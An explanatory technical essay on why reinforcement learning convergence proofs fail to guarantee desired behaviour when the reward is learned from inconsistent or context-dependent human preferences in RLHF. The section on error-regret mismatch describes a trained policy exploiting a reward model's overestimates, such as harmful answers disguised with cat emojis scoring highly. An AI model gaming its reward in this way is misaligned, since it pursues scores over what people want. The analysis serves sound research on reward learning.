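# Why standard reinforcement learning convergence results fail when the reward is learned from inconsistent or context-dependent human preferences

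## Rewards, convergence and human feedback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number, and in the classical theory it comes from a fixed rule, such as one point for each second that a robot stays upright. Mathematicians have proved that, with such a rule and enough experience, several algorithms learn to act in the way that earns the most reward.

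For many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer or doing a graceful backflip, nobody can write down a formula for the reward, but most people can tell which of two attempts is better. Developers therefore collect human judgements, fit a statistical model to them and use the model's output as the reward. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it is a standard part of chatbot training.

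Human judgements are noisy, they conflict and they change. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces reinforcement learning from human feedback through economics, psychology and control theory, and lists the premises it inherited from them. The paper distinguishes assumptions, which are explicit premises backed by a theoretical literature, from presumptions, which practitioners adopt without such backing. One presumption is that maximising a reward function remains sound even though users' preferences shift over time and between contexts. If that is wrong, some of the guarantees from the convergence proofs no longer hold, though others do.

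### States, actions and values

The standard mathematical setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates it with a thermostat that must learn to keep a room at 70°F. At each step, the thermostat faces a state, the room's temperature, and takes an action, turning the heater on or off. The next temperature may be partly random, but it depends only on the current temperature and the action, not on anything earlier, which is what "Markov" means. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action, here 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, that the system uses to choose its actions, such as "heater on below 70°F, otherwise off".

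Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor, gamma, a number below 1, so later rewards count for less. The value of a policy from a given state is the discounted total reward it collects on average from there. Suppose the heater adds one degree per step, the room loses one degree per step without it, and gamma is 0.9. Starting from 65°F, the policy just described earns nothing for three steps and 1 at every step after that, so its value is 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ + … = 7.29. Leaving the heater off permanently has a value of 0 from the same state. From 70°F, the first policy has a value of 10, the highest possible, because a reward of 1 at every step gives a discounted total of 1/(1 − gamma).

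A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual conditions under which at least one such policy exists: finitely many states and actions, a gamma below 1, and transition probabilities and a reward function that stay the same over time. The last condition holds automatically in a board game or a physics simulator, because the designer wrote the reward function and nobody changes it afterwards.

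### Three claims about convergence

A learning algorithm repeatedly updates a policy or a table of estimated values. It converges if the policy or values get arbitrarily close to some limit and stay that close. A convergence claim has to specify what converges, because the latest policy (the last iterate) can keep cycling while the average of all policies so far (the average iterate) converges.

The simplest case is value iteration, which starts with a guess about how much each action is worth in each state. Each round recomputes the guess as the immediate reward plus the discounted worth of the best next action. Chen and colleagues show that after k rounds the largest error is at most gamma^k times the initial largest error, where gamma is the discount factor. With gamma at 0.9, it takes 44 rounds to bring this bound below one per cent of the initial error. The proof uses the same reward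 function in every round.

When someone reports that a training method converges, they may have any of three claims in mind:

1. Training settles: the policy stops changing.
2. Training settles on the best policy for the reward in use.
3. That policy is what people want.

In the thermostat example, a badly tuned algorithm might settle on leaving the heater off, which is a poor policy even by its own reward function. A better algorithm finds the best policy for that reward, which keeps the room near 70°F around the clock. But if the people in the house like 70°F by day and 62°F at night, this policy leaves them too hot to sleep. No theorem about the algorithm could have caught this mistake, because it lies in the reward.

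The classical theorems concern only whether the algorithm converges and whether the resulting policy is optimal for the given reward function. In that setting, the reward function defines the task, so whether it is the right one is not a mathematical question. When a model of human judgement replaces it, the claim that the resulting policy is what people want becomes empirical. That claim also presupposes that people want something reasonably definite.

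### From comparisons to a policy

The modern form of the method goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). They showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. They fitted a reward function to the answers and used a standard algorithm to train the policy to maximise it. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The fitting continued during training, so the reward kept changing while the policy was learning from it. Christiano and colleagues warned that the learned reward "may be non-stationary", so they preferred policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy's parameters directly towards higher reward. This was a sensible engineering choice, but it was based on those methods' earlier success with changing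 rewards rather than on a proof.

The version for language models follows the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. Here the state is a prompt x, the action is a whole response y, and the policy π gives the probability of each response to each prompt.

Developers first train a language model to imitate example answers written by contractors. The trained model is both the starting point for further training and the reference policy, written π_ref. Contractors then give feedback by ranking responses to the same prompt. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

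The developers then fit a reward model, which is a reward function fitted to human judgements and usually takes the form of a neural network. To get from comparisons to scores they need some assumption about how the two are related, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend only on the difference between their scores:

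P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Fitting means choosing the network's parameters so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the average over all pairs of

loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

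with y_w the winner and y_l the loser. If the winner leads by two points the loss is about 0.13; if it trails by two points the loss is about 2.13. So the fit punishes confident mistakes heavily and pays little for widening a lead that is already large.

Two features of this formula matter a great deal later. Adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt changes nothing, so comparisons never fix the level of the reward, only the gaps. And the formula has no place for the judge. If 73% of people prefer one response, the best-fitting gap is one point, whether everyone leans mildly the same way or a firm majority faces a firm minority. (Across many responses the fitted ranking then comes close to a ranking by average chance of winning, known as the Borda count.)

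In the InstructGPT work, labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Reward models trained on data from four-fifths of the labellers predicted those labellers' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6%. A reward model thus predicts a labeller's choices about as well as another labeller would. The quarter or so of judgements that the models fail to predict could be slips or real differences of opinion, and accuracy figures cannot separate the two.

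In the last step the developers freeze the reward model, meaning that they stop updating it, and train the policy against it. They do not simply maximise the score. The reward model has only seen responses of a certain kind, and far away from those its scores mean little. So they add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy away from the reference policy, and maximise

average of r(x, y) − beta × KL(π, π_ref)

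The KL divergence here is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the reference probability. The number beta sets how much a given departure costs. This problem has an exact solution, which Chen and colleagues give in the form

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / beta ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In words, the best policy takes the reference policy and multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Take two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy and one point apart in score. With beta at 1 the new policy produces the better one 73% of the time, which is exactly the share of judges who preferred it. With beta at 0.2 the figure is above 99%. A weak penalty therefore turns a divided vote into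 near-unanimous behaviour.

The unknown level of the reward does not affect the result of this formula, because any constant added to all the scores for a prompt cancels against Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, since it is a sum over every possible response, so training has to approach the solution by sampling. Alternatively, direct preference optimisation rearranges the formula to express the reward in terms of the policy, then fits the policy directly to the comparisons. It needs no separate reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption.

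Developers can also repeat the process by collecting new comparisons on the latest policy, fitting a new reward model and training the policy again. The reward stays fixed within each round but changes between rounds. The InstructGPT team described this option but took most of their comparisons from the models trained by imitation. Training in many rounds has since become common, and Lambert describes leading models of 2026 as products of many iterations.

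### One step or many

A thermostat acts repeatedly, and each action affects the temperature it faces later. In the standard recipe, a chatbot acts only once per episode. The policy responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends. Researchers call this a bandit problem. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a decision process with a horizon of one step and a gamma of 1. The paper contrasts this with the training of agents, which are programs that call tools, browse or move about over many steps. In agent training, rewards arrive along the way, gamma is below 1, and the agent sees only part of the state of the world.

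Which parts of classical theory apply depends on whether the problem has one step or many. Much of that theory concerns passing values back from later states to earlier ones, and a one-step problem has no later states. For an ordinary chatbot, which is treated as a one-step problem, the main questions are therefore whether the reward stays fixed during optimisation and whether it measures anything worth optimising. The multi-step theory matters mainly for agents and robots. The 2017 robot tasks were multi-step from the start, and a conversation over several turns can be too if the developers choose to model it that way.

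### Five kinds of inconsistency

Writers on RLHF use "inconsistent" for at least five different things.

Random errors are slips that a judge would correct on a second look, such as clicking on the wrong clip. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. In a preference cycle, a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. For example, someone might prefer a brief answer to a thorough one, the thorough one to a friendly one, and the friendly one to the brief one. No set of scores for the three answers can reproduce these preferences.

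Human judgements may differ depending on who is judging or for what purpose, even if each person judges consistently for a given purpose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a cautious answer that people welcome in a safety-critical setting but dislike in casual conversation. The setting is a hidden context if the reward model receives no information about it.

Drift is a change in a judge's standards over time. Lambert and colleagues mention annotators whose preferences shift while labelling a long series of examples, which the fitting procedure treats as independent. Policy-dependent feedback also changes over time, but it changes because the learner does. People judge the same behaviour differently depending on the policy they have been seeing. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) showed this effect experimentally in the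 numerical feedback that people give to a learning agent. A trainer may praise a mediocre action early on and criticise it once the agent has improved, which *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) counts as a useful teaching strategy. If the agent's policy stopped changing, policy-dependent changes in feedback would stop too, but drift would continue.

Inconsistent preference labels can have different causes that look alike in a dataset, and the standard treatment is to regard the inconsistency as random error and average it away. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this is often a mistake. Annotators may read "helpful" as informative, emotionally supportive or actionable, and so answer different questions. On some items they may have no preference and answer only because the form requires it. When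 Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. Removing annotators can flip a close vote by chance, so this result alone is not conclusive. But they also found that the inconsistency was skewed in particular directions, and collecting more labels does not average out skewed errors.

### What the method takes for granted

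Lambert and colleagues list the presumption about shifting preferences alongside four assumptions: that human preferences and goals exist, that all of them can be measured, that a higher reward corresponds to better behaviour, and that reward maximisation problems have optimal solutions. Their other presumptions are that finite data are enough to reach those solutions in complex environments, that pairwise preferences are an adequate basis for human values, that one model can represent many users by aggregating their preferences, that the model contains no preferences except those in the data collected for it, and that training extracts users' preferences uniformly.

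The usual justification for representing preferences as a number is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. If an agent's preferences are complete (any two options are comparable), transitive (no cycles) and meet two further conditions on choices between gambles, then the agent chooses as if maximising the average of some utility function. Lambert says in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a course lecture, that essentially none of these conditions is met in RLHF. Even where they are met, the theorem applies to one agent and provides no method for combining the preferences of forty contractors into a single function.

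Lambert concludes that RLHF takes over the optimisers of reinforcement learning without their convergence guarantees, because those guarantees assume a single reward in closed form. This conclusion is too strong as stated. The convergence argument for value iteration requires the same state and action to receive the same reward every time, but that reward need not have a closed form. A frozen reward model meets this requirement even if it was trained on inconsistent judgements, since a neural network with fixed parameters returns the same score for the same input. Convergence and optimality results can still apply to such a model, and the problem is whether the optimum is what people want. Lambert's objection is stronger when developers refit the reward model during training, and stronger still when the policy influences the judgements meant to guide it.

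## Where the classical proofs use a fixed reward

The convergence proofs use the fixed reward in different places, depending on the algorithm. In the proofs for Q-learning, which learns how much each action is worth, a fixed reward makes two terms cancel. In the proofs for policy gradient methods, it lets small gains add up.

### The Q-learning update

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his 1989 doctoral thesis. The algorithm keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each state s and action a. The entry estimates the discounted total reward from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. Suppose the learner takes action a in state s, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. It then changes that one entry to

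new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + gamma × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

and leaves the rest of the table alone. The step size α lies between 0 and 1. The expression in square brackets, called the target, combines the reward just received with the table's own estimate of what the next state is worth.

In the thermostat example with gamma at 0.9, the room is at 67°F, the heater goes on, and the temperature rises to 68°F. The reward is 0 because 67°F is outside the two-degree band. If the best entry for 68°F is 9, the target is 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. If the old entry for turning the heater on at 67°F is 7 and the step size is 0.1, the new entry is 7 + 0.1 × (8.1 − 7) = 7.11.

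Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that every entry converges with probability 1 to its correct value, written Q*(s, a). Their theorem requires that rewards are bounded, that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, and that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Another condition is easy to miss because it appears earlier, in the description of the task. The reward may be random, but its mean "depends only on the state and action", so it cannot change with the date, the person judging, or what the learner did last week.

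### The step where the reward cancels

The easiest way to see what this condition does is to remove the randomness. Imagine a learner that knows the mean reward r(s, a) and the probability P(s′ | s, a) of each next state, and that updates the whole table at once. Each update applies the Bellman operator T, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

(TQ)(s, a) = r(s, a) + gamma × Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

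This is value iteration, written for a table of actions. Now take two different tables, Q₁ and Q₂, apply T to both and subtract:

(TQ₁)(s, a) − (TQ₂)(s, a) = [ r(s, a) − r(s, a) ] + gamma × Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × [ max Q₁(s′, ·) − max Q₂(s′, ·) ]

The first bracket is zero. In the second, the two maxima differ by at most the largest difference between the tables, and averaging over next states cannot increase that difference. The largest gap between TQ₁ and TQ₂ is therefore at most gamma times the largest gap between Q₁ and Q₂, so T is a contraction. Ding's Princeton thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), writes out every line of this argument. Rawat's *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026) gives the same proof for state values and notes beside the decisive line that the reward terms cancel.

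A perverse reward function gives a contraction with the same factor as a sensible one, because the argument only needs the two copies of r(s, a) to be the same number. If one round used r₁ and the next used r₂, the difference would include r₁ − r₂, which gamma would not shrink. *Value Function Based Reinforcement Learning in Changing Markovian Environments* (Csáji and Monostori, 2008) proves a weaker theorem for that case.

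By Stefan Banach's fixed-point theorem, the contraction T has exactly one fixed point, and applying T repeatedly converges to it from any starting table. The fixed point is unique because T shrinks every nonzero distance between tables. If T left two different tables unchanged, it would also leave the distance between them unchanged.

Rawat also proves that the fixed point gives the best value any policy can achieve, including policies that randomise or remember the whole past. For any policy, the fixed point's value at a state is at least the expected reward now plus gamma times the expected fixed-point value at the next state. Applying this inequality n times shows that the value is at least the policy's expected discounted reward over n steps plus a remainder of order gamma^n, which vanishes as n grows. This argument uses the same r at every step. If r changed with time, the best action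 in a state would generally depend on the time as well, and a table indexed only by state and action could not record it.

### Random errors in the reward

A real learner knows neither r nor P. It sees one reward and one next state per visit. Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, rewrites the update to separate the ideal step from the luck of the draw:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [ (TQ)(s, a) + w ]

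The noise w has two parts, the reward received minus its mean, and gamma times the difference between the value of the state reached and the mean of that value. Tsitsiklis requires the expected value of w to be zero given everything that has happened so far. For the reward part, this means the expected reward at s and a is r(s, a) on every visit, whatever came before.

Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, reach the same conclusion by subtracting Q* from both sides of the update. (They and Tsitsiklis minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, which only changes the signs.) The mean cost of the current step cancels against the mean cost inside Q*, so on average each target is closer to Q* than the table was, by a factor of gamma. This cancellation requires the mean cost at the current visit to equal the mean cost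 that defines Q*.

The step sizes must satisfy two conditions for every state and action. Their sum must be infinite, so that the entry can move any distance from a bad starting value. The sum of their squares must be finite, so that the noise dies out. A step size of 1/n at the nth visit works, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit while 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to about 1.64. A constant step size of 0.1 meets only the first condition, so the entry keeps fluctuating with the latest samples.

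With step sizes of 1/n, each entry is the plain average of all its past targets. In a one-step problem, such as the usual chatbot set-up, there is no next state, so the entry is the average of the rewards. Suppose a judge gives a certain answer 1 point 70% of the time and 0 points otherwise. The standard deviation of a single judgement is 0.46, so the typical error of the average is about 0.046 after 100 judgements and 0.0046 after 10,000. Independent noise that doubles the variance also doubles the number of judgements needed for the same precision, but the average still converges to 0.7.

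The original proof by Watkins and Dayan illustrates the role of averaging with a card game. Each experience has a card showing the state, action, reward, next state and step size, and the cards are stacked with the newest on top. To take action a in state s, a player works down to the first card showing s and a, then tosses a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the step size on that card. On heads, the player collects the card's reward, moves to its next state and continues with the cards below. On tails, the player discards the card and looks further down for another match. If the player reaches the bottom of the deck, they receive the learner's initial guess as the final reward and the game ends.

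The optimal values of this game are exactly the entries of the current Q table. As the deck grows, the game's average reward for s and a approaches the true mean, because each card is an unbiased sample. The game therefore approaches the real task, and its optimal values approach Q*. Regehr and Ayoub (2021), in *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely*, turn this into a bound. The table's error is at most gamma times its largest error since some earlier time, plus the gap between the game's rewards and the real ones, plus terms for the transition probabilities and for very old cards. Every term after the first goes to zero, and repeated multiplication by gamma then shrinks the first toward zero. But the reward gap can only go to zero if there is a single reward function for the game's rewards to approach.

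The classical proofs still hold when human slips average out. Some slips that don't average out are also harmless. For example, if a judge presses the wrong button 10% of the time, an average score of p becomes 0.1 + 0.8p. This biases the score, but it scales and shifts all rewards in the same way, so the best policy stays the same in a task that never ends or always lasts the same number of steps.

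Disagreement between people can also count as noise. If each judgement comes from a person drawn at random from a fixed pool, the mean reward at s and a is the pool's average, which depends only on s and a. The theorem then applies, and Q-learning finds the best policy for that average reward. The theorem doesn't address whether anyone wants that policy, or what a reward model would learn from comparisons made by such a pool. The condition fails when standards drift or judges react to the policy, because the mean then changes. It also fails when one person scores a whole conversation, because their early scores help to predict their later ones. In that case the proof does not apply as it stands, though the algorithm may still converge.

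Tsitsiklis's version allows unbounded rewards as long as their variance is finite. It also allows the learner to choose its next experiment based on past results, which the 1992 proof implicitly did not. Neither extension relaxes the requirement on the mean.

### Policy gradient

Policy gradient methods do without the table of optimal values. They describe the policy by a list of parameters θ and define an objective J(θ), the policy's average discounted return from the starting states. Each update moves the parameters a little way uphill:

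new θ = old θ + η × ∇J(θ)

where η is the step size and ∇J is the gradient, the direction in which J rises fastest. The policy gradient theorem, which Ding proves in several versions, makes the gradient computable from experience. It is proportional to the average of

∇ log π(a | s) × Q^π(s, a)

over the states and actions that the policy visits, where Q^π(s, a) is the return from taking a in s and then following the current policy. Actions with high returns thus become more likely. The reward enters through Q^π, and random errors in it do little harm for the same reason as before: if they have zero mean, the average gradient is unchanged.

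The standard argument here relies on an upper bound on J rather than on a contraction. If η is small enough compared with the curvature of J, each exact gradient step raises J by at least η/2 times the squared length of the gradient. For rewards between 0 and 1, J is at most 1/(1 − gamma). The total gain over all steps cannot exceed that bound, so the gradient must shrink to zero.

The gains from successive updates add up to the total increase in J only if the reward is the same at every step. If the reward changes after each step, J may rise a little at every update and drop each time the reward changes, so the sum of the gains has no upper bound. The gradient then need not shrink, and the policy can keep changing forever.

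Even with a fixed reward, a vanishing gradient may mean only that the policy is approaching a saddle point or a local maximum much worse than the best policy. A vanishing gradient therefore comes close to establishing the first of the three claims about convergence, that training settles, but falls well short of establishing the second, that it settles on the best policy.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves a stronger result for the tabular softmax policy, which has one parameter for each state and action and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their parameters. Exact gradient ascent converges to the best policy if every state has a positive probability of being the starting state. The paper leaves open whether it converges without this condition. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*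 (2023), a survey, gives the theorem's upper limit on the step size as (1 − gamma)³/8, which is 0.000125 when gamma is 0.9.

The proof cannot simply wait for the gradient to vanish. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) gives the gradient for each parameter as

1 / (1 − gamma) × d(s) × π(a | s) × A(s, a)

where d(s) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in s, and the advantage A(s, a) is how much better a is than the policy's average behaviour there. Because of the factor π(a | s), a policy that almost never tries the right action has a gradient near zero too. The 2019 proof therefore first shows that the value of every state rises steadily to a limit. It then supposes that some action is still better than the policy's average behaviour in that limit, and derives a contradiction from the way the parameters would have to move. With a reward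 that kept changing, the values might have no limit, and the argument could not start.

The same factor makes convergence slow. Suppose a one-step problem has two actions whose rewards are 1 and 0. When the policy chooses the better action half the time, the product of probability and advantage is 0.25. When it does so once in a thousand tries, the product is about 0.001, so learning is about 250 times slower. The 2020 paper proves that the distance from the optimal value eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but the constant depends on the lowest probability the policy gives the best action during training.

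*Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) also notes that, outside degenerate cases, the softmax objective has no stationary point. The policy approaches the optimum only as some parameters go to infinity. Penalizing probabilities close to zero makes the problem better behaved and gives an explicit bound on the number of steps, but according to the survey that bound grows with 1/(1 − gamma)⁶, which is a factor of a million at gamma = 0.9.

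### Training against a frozen reward model

If a frozen reward model, r̂, replaces r, every step of the Q-learning and tabular softmax proofs still holds, because r̂'s scores are bounded on a finite set of inputs. With a table, enough exploration and suitable step sizes, training converges to the best policy for r̂, however inconsistent the human judgements r̂ was trained on. Only the third claim, that people want this policy, is no longer supported.

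One practical condition is that the input contains everything the score depends on. When a model scores a whole conversation, the score depends on more than the latest message. Developers can meet this condition by including the conversation so far in the state. In the one-step set-up, they avoid the problem by treating the complete response as a single action.

The policy gradient argument still applies with a KL penalty, even though the penalty makes scores change during training. Implementations often subtract the penalty from the score of each response. Because the penalty depends on the current policy, a given response's net score changes even when the reward model is frozen. The argument requires a fixed objective but not fixed scores, and the penalised objective is the same function of the parameters throughout training. Ding derives the gradient for a closely related objective, which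 adds a bonus for randomness in the policy.

### From reward error to lost return

The bounds below assume that people have a definite reward function r, and they limit how much reward is lost by optimising r̂ instead of r. They are meaningless if people's preferences are cyclic, because then no such r exists. Let e be the largest absolute difference between r̂(s, a) and r(s, a) over all states and actions.

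The first bound follows from the cancellation that failed earlier. Let D be the largest difference between the optimal values under the two rewards. Both sets of values are fixed points of their own Bellman operators, so D is at most e, the leftover from the rewards, plus gamma × D. Rearranging gives

value error ≤ e / (1 − gamma)

which Csáji and Monostori prove for costs. They then combine it with an older result: a policy that looks one step ahead and relies on values that are wrong by at most D loses at most 2 × gamma × D / (1 − gamma). Together these give

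loss of return ≤ 2 × gamma × e / (1 − gamma)²

With gamma at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the maximum return is 10. An error of 0.1 gives a bound of 18, which is uninformative because it exceeds that maximum. An error of 0.01 gives a bound of 1.8.

These figures are too pessimistic for a policy trained to the optimum of a frozen reward model. The bound covers a policy that uses the real task for one step of lookahead and the model's values for everything after that. A policy trained on the frozen model is optimal for r̂ throughout, so a more direct argument applies. Csáji and Monostori mention that changing the reward by at most e changes the value of any fixed policy by at most e/(1 − gamma). The value computed with r̂ can therefore be too high by that amount for the trained policy and too low by the same amount for the truly best policy, so the loss is at most 2e/(1 − gamma).

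| Largest reward error e | Value error, at most | Loss with one-step lookahead, at most | Loss when the policy is optimal for r̂, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 18 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The values in the last column can be reached. Suppose one action is worth 0.6 at every step and another 0.4, and the model is wrong by 0.1 on each, so both score 0.5. The policy may then choose the worse action at every step, losing 0.2 each time and 2 in total. As a share of the maximum return, the loss is at most 2e, whatever gamma is. A reward model with a small error everywhere is therefore a good target for training, even over many steps.

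### When the average error is small

Training a reward model minimises its average error over the training data, and a test set measures its average error over similar data. Both averages can be very small even when the model's largest error is very large.

Suppose that in a one-step problem, 1% of the training data consists of answers in an unusual style. The reward model gives these answers a 1 when the correct score is 0, and scores all others correctly, so its average error is 0.01. If the error were at most 0.01 on every answer, the trained policy could lose at most 0.02 in reward. Here, the policy may switch entirely to the unusual style and earn a true reward of 0.

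In a summary of their paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) use the term "error-regret mismatch" for cases where a learned reward has low error on the training distribution, but a policy that is optimal for it is bad for the true reward. They measure how bad a policy is by its regret, scaled from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst. They call a data distribution "safe" if every reward model with an average error below some threshold leads to a policy with regret below some limit.

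Their first result is that if the training data gives every state-action pair some positive probability, there is always a threshold for the average error low enough to make the distribution safe. But the threshold they derive is proportional to the probability of the rarest pair, and they show that it cannot be improved by more than a factor of √2. Suppose gamma is 0.9, rewards range from 0 to 1, returns range from 0 to 10, and a regret of 10% is acceptable. With a million state-action pairs, all equally common in the data, the average error has to be below about 0.00000007. Language has far more than a million possible responses, and some are much rarer than others.

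If one instead fixes an error threshold in advance, many data distributions are unsafe. A distribution is unsafe whenever the state-action pairs of some bad policy make up a smaller share of the data than the threshold, because a reward model can then greatly overrate those pairs while being accurate everywhere else. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that has learned to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. Harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space are almost absent from the training data, so the reward model can score them highly with hardly any effect on its average error.

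Collecting different data may not help. If a task has a hundred bad policies that share no state-action pairs, every data distribution gives at least one of them 1% of its probability or less, so at an error threshold of 1% every distribution is unsafe. Fluri and colleagues prove a similar negative result for training with a KL penalty, with a stricter condition on how rare the bad behaviour must be. Their positive result for this case guarantees only that the trained policy will have less regret than the reference policy.

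These are worst-case theorems. A single bad reward model makes a distribution unsafe by this definition, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge this, and they leave open how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause. Still, the worst case can't be dismissed as a freak accident, because a policy optimiser moves towards high scores, including those that are high because the reward model overestimates the reward.

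These problems can arise even with a single judge whose preferences are stable and coherent, because the data would have the same gaps. Inconsistent judgements can make the reward model worse, but a bad policy trained against a frozen reward model is not by itself evidence of inconsistency.

### Tables and neural networks

The strongest guarantees so far assume that values are stored in a table, but developers train chatbots with neural networks. Watkins and Dayan warned that Q-learning may not converge correctly with any representation other than a table. The reward still cancels in the Bellman operator when a neural network stores the values. But a network cannot represent every table, so after each application of the operator the learner has to find the nearest table the network can represent, and this step can enlarge the differences that the operator has just shrunk. Deep Q-networks,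 the neural version of Q-learning, compute their targets from a slowly updated copy of the network. Ding describes this as a way to stabilise training, and it has no general proof of convergence.

Policy gradient methods have similar trouble, even without neural networks. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) studies one-step problems in which each action has a short list of features and the policy scores each action by a weighted sum of its features. The proof first shows that the policy settles on a single action. Showing that this action is the best one requires an extra assumption about how the features of different actions relate. When each action has its own separate feature, as in a table, the paper recovers the classical result. So even in a one-step problem with a fixed reward, a guarantee that training settles on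 the best policy, and not just on some policy, can depend on how the actions are represented.

Rawat concludes that reinforcement learning has no global convergence guarantees outside tabular settings, and that algorithms can settle on inferior policies without warning. This does not mean that they usually do. In one simulation, Rawat ran eight families of algorithms, with ten random seeds each, on an engine replacement problem with two states and a known reward. All eight came within 0.1 of the optimal values, which are 5.34 and 4.31. Tabular Q-learning was off by 0.02 on average after 50,000 steps, and a deep Q-network by 0.08 after 40,000. These errors do not rank the algorithms, because they were trained on different amounts of data, and a two-state problem is a very easy test.

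A large language model therefore falls outside the strongest theorems even without human preferences. It does not use a table of values, it will never try every response to every prompt, and its developers stop training long before any limit. Learning the reward from preferences breaks one more assumption, that the reward is fixed. If a training run oscillates, inconsistent feedback is one possible cause, along with the step size, the network and sampling noise. Developers can freeze the reward model and repeat the run. If the oscillation persists, a moving reward cannot be the cause.

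## What one reward function makes of conflicting judgements

Training against a frozen reward model has a fixed target, which comes from the Bradley-Terry fit. The fit returns scores even when no scores can reproduce people's choices, and the rule it follows is known exactly.

### Matching the number of wins

Take one prompt and suppose people have compared several responses to it. Let n(a, b) be the number of times they compared a with b, p(a, b) the share of those comparisons that a won, and r(a) the score of a. The total loss is

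loss = − Σ over pairs of n(a, b) × [ p(a, b) log σ( r(a) − r(b) ) + p(b, a) log σ( r(b) − r(a) ) ]

If r(a) rises slightly, the loss changes at the rate

Σ over b of n(a, b) × [ σ( r(a) − r(b) ) − p(a, b) ]

At the minimum this rate is zero for every response, so

Σ over b of n(a, b) × σ( r(a) − r(b) ) = Σ over b of n(a, b) × p(a, b)

The left-hand side is the number of wins the scores predict for a, and the right-hand side is the number of comparisons a won. The fitted scores therefore predict every response's total wins correctly, but their predictions can be wrong for every pair. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this condition to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results.

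The loss is convex in the scores, so any local minimum is also a global one. It reaches that minimum at finite scores if, for every way of splitting the responses into two groups, each group won at least one comparison against the other. These scores are unique apart from a constant added to all of them. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) restate this 1957 result in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*. They found that the condition held for 1,320 of the 1,399 prompts in CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which an average of about 17 people ranked four responses to each prompt. When the condition fails, for instance because one response won every comparison, some scores grow without limit unless the loss includes a small penalty on large scores.

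*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) describes the same minimum in terms of KL divergence. The loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between the true and predicted choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. The fit therefore converges to the Bradley-Terry model closest to people's real preferences on the pairs they compared, with more common pairs counting more.

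In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on data that satisfied the Bradley-Terry assumption and on data altered to violate it without changing the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores. With 131,072 comparisons, the typical error in the learned scores was below 0.1 in both cases. The predicted probabilities were off by 2.8 percentage points on the unaltered data and 6.6 points on the altered data. More comparisons would bring the learned scores closer to the best-fitting ones, but part of the 6.6-point error would remain even with unlimited data.

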